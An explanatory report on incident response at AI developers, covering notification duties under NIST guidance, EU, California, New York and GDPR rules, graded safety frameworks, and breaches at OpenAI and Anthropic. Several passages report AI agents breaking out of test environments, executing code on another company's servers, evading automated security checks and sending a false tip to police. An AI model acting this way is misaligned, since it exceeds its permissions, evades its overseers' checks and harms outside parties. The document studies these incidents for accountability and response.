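# How AI developers respond to security breaches: notifying third parties and vendors, and reviewing what went wrong

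## What incident response is and who has to be told

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and learning from a security breach. The standard guidance in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that issued its first incident response handbook in 1991, according to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need incident response, as other firms do, because outsiders try to break into their systems, which hold customers' data and models that cost a great deal to train.

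In 2026, developers needed to respond to a less familiar kind of incident, in which their AI agents entered strangers' computer systems during training or testing. AI agents are models with tools that let them run programs and use the internet over many steps. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent activity between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally of all such cases is above 80. He sells security services to the kind of company that gets hit, and others may define a case differently, but the roughly 30 cases come from the developers' disclosures.

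### The stages of a response

NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is voluntary for private companies. The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. At that time, most incidents were narrow and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and advise teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them, often well before recovery ends. They also dropped step-by-step instructions because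 the details change too often for a fixed document. A response team usually goes through preparation, detection, containment, scoping, notification, recovery and review, in that order.

Preparation covers what must be in place before an incident: a policy naming who may shut systems down, inventories of machines and data, logs, contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose their own incidents, and a way to reach affected parties. It also includes a channel for outsiders to report problems. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a stranger who claims that one of the organisation's machines is attacking theirs, and want staff to take such reports seriously. For an AI developer, such a report could be the first sign that an agent has escaped.

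Detection begins with events, which are anything observable on a computer system, from a login to a software update. Monitoring tools filter a huge volume of events down to a number that people can read. NIST, following federal law, defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. A team declares an incident when what it sees meets criteria written in advance, so the declaration can come after the first alert, sometimes long after.

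Containment means stopping the breach from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account. Teams sometimes delay it on purpose to watch the intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the time to reach other systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first. AI agents complicate containment because one agent may have access to many services at once. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that isolating a single machine may then achieve little, and that responders may also need to revoke the agent's credentials. A developer can switch off its own agent, but that doesn't remove a program or new account the agent has left on someone else's server.

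Scoping means establishing which systems, data and outside parties the breach touched, and over what period. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of incident response. They recommend looking for traces on other potential targets as well as on the machines known to be involved, since a superficial search can miss an intrusion that continues elsewhere. With AI systems, investigators often cannot rerun the events, because the same model may act differently under similar conditions, so they depend on whatever records were kept.

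Notification means telling a particular affected party or an authority privately and directly, while public disclosure means telling everyone, usually in a blog post or report. Nelson and colleagues distinguish both from coordination among the people handling the incident and from the voluntary sharing of technical information about attacks with peers.

During recovery, staff check that the backups are clean and sound, then use them to restore normal operation, changing passwords and repairing flaws. Review is listed last, though parts of it start earlier. The team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons, and in a serious case meets with everyone involved to discuss what happened and how well the response worked. Nelson and colleagues want the analysis to reach underlying or systemic causes. They ask organisations to explain in public updates what they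 are doing to recover and prevent a recurrence, but not to publish the analysis.

### Being broken into, and breaking into others

All of this guidance assumes an intruder from outside. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published separate voluntary guidance for incidents caused by the AI itself, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the system or its information is the target of an ordinary one.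 If an agent breaks into another organisation, the event is a control incident for the developer and an ordinary intrusion for the victim. NIST may make the same division in its main guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the guide could get one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The definition leaves out agents that an adversary has steered, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page. The Mitiga executive considers this a blind spot. He also objects more broadly that the agencies wrote for organisations that train and test agents and offered little to organisations that agents break into.

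When an AI company's agent breaks into another organization's systems, the company has a command-by-command record of what the agent did, which criminal intruders would keep to themselves. The affected organization sees only its own end of the traffic and may not know whose it is, so neither side can reconstruct the whole breach alone. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an intrusion and went to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI named itself five days later, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

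Sometimes an organisation other than the developer or the target has the records of an incident. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw agents take unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, and it found no resulting harm. The institute ran the tests, but the agents belonged to their developers, and the targets had no part in either role.

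Nobody may know what happened, since a developer may run more agents than its staff could watch. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the summer's case, similar incidents came to light at other firms, which had not discovered or disclosed them before. The victim's chance of an explanation then depends on whether the developer searches its own logs and discloses what it finds.

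### Who can use the information

An affected third party is an organisation outside the developer whose systems, accounts or data were involved in the breach. It usually benefits most from being told, because it can then close the entry point, replace stolen passwords, search its logs for the right dates and addresses, and warn its users.

If the intruder used a flaw in a piece of software, the maker of that software needs to know too, because only the maker can fix it for everybody. The established procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to its maker so that a fix can come out before the details do. The standard handbook is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing US centre that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that must repair them. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes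 the procedure as repeatedly asking what to do with the knowledge and who else needs to know what, and when, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. CERT/CC advises against the older term "responsible disclosure" because software makers and finders disagreed over whether it was irresponsible to publish without a fix or to fix slowly. An AI developer whose agent has used an unknown flaw is in the finder's position, except that its agent found the flaw by breaking in through it.

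Vendors, which supply the developer with software, hosting, data or testing services, can help protect others. A hosting company sees traffic across many customers and may be able to use what it learns from an attack on one to stop a similar attack on another. A testing firm that has left one evaluation environment (the isolated system, or sandbox, in which a developer tests a model) open to the internet can check the other environments it set up. Customers can change their passwords, watch for fraud or take their business elsewhere.

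Regulators can compare cases across companies and check whether each followed the rules. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to report control incidents and near-misses to two specialist government centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. The police can trace and prosecute an intruder, and they too would want a prompt correction if the supposed intruder turns out to be a test that went wrong. Telling the public also informs other developers, who can look for the same failure in their own systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance among all the measures they considered, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

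### Four dates and the lags between them

Four dates describe the timing of any response: when the breach begins, when it is detected, when the affected party hears about it from the source, and when the public hears. The detection lag is the time from the first date to the second, and the notification lag is the time from the second to the third.

Both depend on what counts as detection. Suppose a developer is testing an agent, and on 1 March the agent logs in to a small accounting firm's server. On 3 March an automatic monitor raises an alert, but nobody reads it until 20 March, when an engineer opens it and sees traffic to someone else's machine. The security team argues about it and declares an incident on 2 April, calls the accounting firm on 5 April, and publishes a blog post on 19 April.

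| What counts as detection | Date | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 3 March | 2 days | 33 days |
| An engineer reads the alert | 20 March | 19 days | 16 days |
| The team declares an incident | 2 April | 32 days | 3 days |

The accounting firm waited 35 days in every row. Detection properly means the first alert or observation that reveals the breach, whether or not anyone acted on it, so the notification lag here is 33 days. A company that counts from the declaration can truthfully say it told the victim within three days, but that hides the month in which the developer had the information and did not use it.

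Published figures mix these intervals. The Mitiga executive lists the 72 days that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected alongside the 84 days between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to the country. The 72 days are a detection lag, while the 84 days combine a detection lag and a notification lag in unknown proportions. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security reports a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure, across 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. That figure doesn't distinguish a developer that noticed on the first day and waited ten weeks to disclose from one that noticed on day 69 and disclosed the next day. It also leaves out undisclosed incidents, so the true median is probably longer.

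### Telling early, and reasons to wait

Early notice gives the affected party time to change stolen passwords and save evidence before it is deleted. If the accounting firm keeps its access logs for 30 days, the call on 5 April comes too late for it to see what happened between 1 and 5 March. If the call had come on 21 March, the firm would still have had the whole record. Delay also hurts the developer, because its investigators need the firm's evidence.

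However, early statements are often wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies' first accounts differed materially on how the intruder got in, even though both had begun to investigate. A mistaken notice can cause needless work at one organisation and falsely reassure another. But the sender can mark a first notice as provisional, and Nelson and colleagues already describe notification as an initial message followed by regular updates.

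Publication can also help attackers. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a fix is in place, and anyone who reads how an agent exploited a flaw can try the same method. This is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public until the software maker has a fix, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident from the victim, since a private call doesn't help copycats. In IT Brew's article, the security chief of the software company Ivanti takes a similar view and would often contact the software's users before making an incident public.

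The police may ask a developer to keep a breach quiet so that a suspect does not learn that investigators are watching. This can make sense when the intruder is human, though it puts anyone still exposed at some risk. If the intruder is the developer's own AI agent, there is no suspect to alert, so this reason mostly doesn't apply.

Companies may also delay telling victims because of legal exposure, a reason that is harder to argue with but that they seldom state. Whatever a developer tells a victim may be used in a lawsuit, so its lawyers have grounds for advising it to say little until the facts are firm. Unlike the other reasons for waiting, this one protects only the developer, and a long silence can give victims another cause for complaint. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance asks developers to share details with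 the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This leaves developers to judge what is appropriate and feasible. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found at the end of November that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such breakouts, though the law already sets deadlines for some kinds of incident.

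## What laws and company policies require

Several laws set deadlines for reporting a security breach or a dangerous AI failure. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to report to a public authority, but not to tell the victims. The EU's data protection law and the breach notification laws of the US states require companies to tell some of those affected, but only when the breach involves personal data. Whether an organisation hears that an AI agent has entered its servers therefore depends mostly on the developer's own policies.

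### Who must report, to whom and by when

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to tell victims or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | None |
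| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | The state | None |
| GDPR, controllers | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | People at high risk, without undue delay |
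| GDPR, processors | Companies that handle personal data for a controller | Personal data breach | Without undue delay | The controller | The controller only |

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55(1)(c), quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of such a model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025,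 but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

"Without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Code is voluntary, and its drafters wrote it with extensive input from AI companies, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes. Following it is one way to show compliance with the Act, and a company that prefers another way must persuade the Commission that its method is adequate. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of operations, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

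These deadlines are for a first report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must supply a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis, and keep the documents for five years. The AI Office would receive much of what a post-incident review contains, including causes that a company would rarely publish.

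Signatories also have to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, as well as their own logs, and give users and third parties a clear way to report them. An organisation that sees strange traffic and suspects an AI agent may have no other way to reach the right team.

The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal reports that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses lawyers' worry about early notice, although the facts in a report could still help someone who sues.

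California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which the statute defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It names four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from one incident
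- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to California if nobody was hurt. The state also exempts the reports it does receive from public records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services is to publish only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Other developers may learn from that summary, but an affected company could not use it to protect itself.

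New York's RAISE Act takes effect too late for the incidents of 2026. It gives developers 72 hours, a fifth of California's normal time.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, distinguishes between the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller may send the information in phases if it does not yet have all the facts. Article 34 requires the controller to also tell the people whose data are affected when the risk to them is high.

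An AI developer is usually the controller for conversations with its consumer chatbot and the processor for files that a business customer sends through the same model. If outsiders steal both, the developer has to report the stolen conversations to the authority and tell the business customer about its files. The customer then has its own 72 hours to report the breach to the authority. Likewise, a hosting or testing firm that handles personal data on the developer's behalf must tell the developer about a breach without undue delay.

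### When the clock starts

All the fixed deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so none of them limits how long the company can take to detect one, even if it never searches its old logs.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* covers the AI Act's parallel rule for high-risk systems, which are closely regulated uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The guide, an anonymous compliance page and so a weak authority, interprets the reporting duty as starting when the provider becomes aware of an incident, even if the incident has not been formally confirmed and the investigation is still under way.

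In the accounting firm example, the due date under a five-day deadline would depend on when the company was considered aware of the breach. If that was 20 March, when the engineer read the alert, the report was due on 25 March. If it was 2 April, the date of the declaration, the report was due on 7 April. If the unread alert of 3 March counted as awareness, which a company would certainly dispute, the deadline passed on 8 March, before anybody had looked at the alert. In any case, the report would have gone to a regulator, and the accounting firm would have had no right to a copy.

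### A model that only its developer uses

If an unreleased model that a developer is testing internally enters another company's servers and copies some files, but nobody is hurt, no rule in the table clearly requires the developer to report the break-in to anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion was close to this. The agents executed code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI named an internal research model as the primary driver, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

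The Next Web argues that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act may not cover the model that did most of the work, because the article's duties apply only once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released this one. The Commission's definition of a provider supports this argument, since a provider must develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under its own name. Article 2(8) of the Act also supports it by exempting research, testing and development before a model's release.

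Recital 115, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This suggests that the duty could begin before release, since companies develop models before releasing them and the word "development" would otherwise add little. But recitals explain a law's purpose and can't create a duty that its articles leave out.

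Another argument that the AI Act covers internal use is based on Recital 97. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, sets out the argument that general-purpose models therefore come under the Act once a company integrates them into a system for internal use. It adds that, under the opposite view, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems built on weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

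A company that gives its engineers an unreleased coding agent to use every day has arguably put a system into service, but one that runs the same agent through a hacking exercise is testing it, and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the drafters had planned trials in mind, so it may still apply when an agent unexpectedly breaks out of its evaluation environment.

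The Commission's guidance only partly answers whether the Act covers internal use. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is in processes essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. When a provider has unsuccessfully contested a model's systemic-risk status, the guidance applies the obligations from the moment the model meets the compute threshold, which can happen during training, long before any release. Elsewhere, however, the guidance refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission notes that the guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of the Act. In April 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* still described the coverage of internal use as not explicitly specified. Lawmakers then amended the Act in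 July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delayed standards and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected, so the older readings need checking against the new text.

If a released model took part in the same break-in, the developer would have to report that model's role, whether or not it had to report the unreleased model's.

Even if the EU AI Act covers the model, the developer has to report only a "serious incident". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. To qualify, a break-in that hurts nobody would have to count as serious harm to property or, if the agent reached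 personal data, perhaps as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It is uncertain whether copying private code is serious harm to property when the owner still has the original.

The Act's definition requires the incident to lead to such harm, but another law firm's summary, OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, describes an incident that "causes or may cause" it. Under that looser wording, a near miss would count, and the case would be much easier to bring within the rule. The Commission's draft guidance on the term doesn't settle the matter for general-purpose models because it covers only high-risk systems, as both Freshfields and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* note.

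The Code of Practice is clearer because it lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category with a five-day deadline. A signatory would struggle to argue that an intrusion into dozens of production servers falls outside that category. But the Code only describes how to comply with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover.

**California.** SB 53 has no comparable gap in coverage. It defines frontier developers by the models they train, without mentioning release, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The difficulty is that when nobody is killed or injured and there is no catastrophe, the only remaining ground for requiring a report is deception of the developer. There is some basis for that in the Hugging Face case. The Next Web reports that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood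 Research, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. A developer could still conclude that this fell short of deception, or that it didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. Any member of the public can use the form, so the affected company could file a report itself if it knew whose agent had broken in.

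**Data protection.** The GDPR applies only if the files contain personal data. If they do, and the affected company falls under European law, that company is the controller and must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A processor must tell the controller about a breach, but the developer isn't the company's processor, so it doesn't have that duty. The developer could therefore be the only one who knows about the breach and have no duty under the GDPR to tell the company. If the agent brought personal data back, the developer's position is less clear, because it would hold other people's data on its own machines and might have duties as a controller.

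### What the companies have promised

Developers could close these gaps by promising more than the law requires, most obviously in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a company manages catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve had done so by the time of the comparison below. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines may give companies a reason to promise less.

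*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. One researcher first scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it addresses moderately but with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

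Overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, so the scores measure how far the companies are from mature industries, and even a good company could score low.

The criterion closest to incident response covers escalation procedures. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Anthropic, G42 (an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) and xAI scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less, which means they barely mentioned the subject or left it out. xAI described its responses in more detail than most but kept discretion over each step.

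Anthropic's 50% is based on a commitment to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", covering pauses in training, responses to security incidents and restrictions on access. This is mostly a promise to write procedures, and an outsider could not tell from it who would do what during an incident.

Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on a separate criterion, sharing information with other companies and governments, where OpenAI scored 10%. It would be easy to take the high score as a promise to warn victims. What Anthropic promised was to notify a US government entity when a model needs stronger protection than its ASL-2 safety standard, and to tell bodies such as the AI safety institutes about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are warnings about what a model can do. They don't commit Anthropic to contact an organisation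 that one of its models has broken into. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose and which is a reason for caution about G42's high marks.)

The frameworks are also better developed for model theft than for loss of control. A company that combined the best existing commitments would score 74% on containment, which in this study means information security against model theft. The median score on mitigations for loss-of-control risks is 6%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols from cybersecurity, whereas nobody yet knows which measures against loss of control work. A developer may therefore have a fairly detailed written plan for preventing model theft but very little on its own agent getting into another organization's network.

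### How the promises have changed

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments that matter after an incident. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately, but its August version reads "we may notify". Google DeepMind's version 2.0 specified that monitoring after a model's release should draw on incidents of misuse and attempted misuse, among other things, but version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0 mentions an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body would review a serious incident.

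A company may shorten a document because it has become less careful, but it may also have found the old wording unworkable or moved the detail to internal manuals. Neither revision came with a clear justification, so readers cannot tell whether the changes reflect lessons learned or weaker commitments.

The grades above apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3, which Anthropic released with a long explanation in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. The grades also predate OpenAI's revision of its response plan after the Hugging Face intrusion. The study therefore shows what companies had committed to in writing before the incidents of 2026, and it may not describe their current policies.

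### Whether anyone has rehearsed

The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues describes current response practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Leaks of personal data fit established procedures, but model theft, tampering with a model, manipulated inputs and misaligned behaviour by a model largely fall outside them. Responders lack clear ways to detect these incidents, attribute them or repair the damage.

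This description is the judgement of specialists, and the agenda does not measure how companies respond. Leaders consulted for the agenda chose and ranked its priorities, and subject experts then wrote each part from their own knowledge. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. The research organisation RAND appointed reviewers without such ties, who checked for bias. The description also fits the low scores for incident procedures in the graded frameworks, though both rest partly on what companies choose to publish.

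The leaders ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but did not place them in their top ten for importance. A playbook sets out in advance who decides what. Gekker and colleagues want a separate playbook for each role because the useful actions differ. A model's developer might revoke access, go back to a known safe version, or restrict what its agents can do. A business that uses the model might disconnect the affected application. An organisation under attack mostly needs help detecting the attack, identifying the attacker, and dealing with police and regulators.

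They also recommend simulating a stolen model or a compromised training process, either in a tabletop exercise or on real systems. These exercises would show whether the people on duty know who may order a shutdown, and whether developers and the businesses that use their models can reach each other. Gekker and colleagues list such exercises among projects still to be launched or expanded, and want companies to validate playbooks this way before adopting them widely. Among the graded frameworks, NVIDIA's promise to hold drills comes closest, but the results of those drills would be far more useful to an outsider than the promise.

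### What a written promise is evidence of

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the documents at face value and checked whether each commitment was present, without judging the quality of the process behind it. A company with strong internal practices and thin documentation could therefore score below one with weak practices and thorough documentation. Companies also sometimes break their written commitments. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

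A published framework is thus good evidence of what a company was willing to be held to when it published, but it doesn't reliably show how its staff will act during an incident. After an incident, outsiders can use it to check what the company did. If the company wrote that it would inform the authorities immediately and then took a month, anyone who knows the dates can see that it broke its promise. They can't make that check if the company wrote only that it "may" inform them.

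Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more won't solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors with access to internal records and staff examine both the products a company sells and its internal use of models, with a fresh review after a serious incident. Their support for Stelling and colleagues isn't wholly independent, since Murray and one of his co-authors also contributed to the auditing paper, and its lead organisation, AVERI, promotes such audits. The two highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and only at the top level could auditors rule out that the company had materially deceived them.

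## When outsiders break into a developer or its supplier

Companies' actions after real break-ins are better evidence than their written policies. In the cases that have become public, their responses depended largely on what the thieves took. Customers whose data they stole usually heard about it within days or weeks. When the thieves took only a developer's own secrets, the developer could keep the theft to itself, as OpenAI did in 2023.

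### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's AI systems, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told all staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the police. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting, citing anonymous sources. Press accounts don't give the exact date of the break-in or the date OpenAI noticed it, so it is unknown how long the company took to detect it.

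OpenAI executives did not disclose the theft publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not call the police because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and therefore not a threat to national security. Disclosure carried little of the usual risk of alerting other attackers to an open security hole, since OpenAI says it had found and fixed the underlying problem.

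Some employees thought this was irrelevant because they feared that hackers working for a foreign state could exploit the same weakness, whoever was responsible this time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the intrusion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*. Aschenbrenner says he lost his job after taking his security concerns to the board, which OpenAI denies.

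Whatever the truth about the dismissal, the critics have the stronger argument about the police. OpenAI didn't tell them because of what it believed about the hacker's identity, which the police are better placed to check than a software company. The arguments for and against telling the public are more evenly balanced. Customers could not have acted on the news, but other developers with similar forums could have checked their own, and a private warning to them would have been enough.

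It is hard to say whether OpenAI would now disclose a similar theft. It disclosed the Mixpanel breach, described below, but that breach involved users' data and would have met the 2023 test for disclosure. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers over the device that month, so a criminal case would have made it public anyway. California's SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report stolen forum posts, since they are not model weights.

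Anthropic had a comparable breach in late October 2026. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. According to NDTV, an Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included business contact information for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic would have had difficulty keeping the breach private because Cathedral announced it.

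Thefts of developers' secrets have become public through leaks to the press, criminal prosecutions and announcements by the intruders. A theft may never become public if the thief stays silent and takes no customer data, as a foreign intelligence service would try to do. OpenAI appears in more of the known cases than its rivals, but that could reflect talkative employees and close press attention as much as weaker security.

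### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Employees had complained about OpenAI's security before the forum intrusion. NDTV cites five people familiar with the matter, who say staff raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and took them to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Employees objected mainly to how widely information circulated. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read about projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, even though employees often modified them.

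OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains no model weights. It says it has also restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

A more specific warning appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from the end of September 2026. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say the company took no extra precautions. The Times saw the messages, which makes them stronger evidence than the recollections of unnamed staff, but they don't show that better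 monitoring would have prevented the intrusion.

Outside researchers also told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of serious flaws, some of which had let them read employees' internal communications. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws raised by independent researchers. Both accounts could be true if the company acted quickly only once the right people had read the reports. Even so, disregarding a report prolongs a breach, just as leaving an alert unread does.

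In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. Its size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material. The staff's complaint about broad access therefore mattered more in 2026 than when they first made it.

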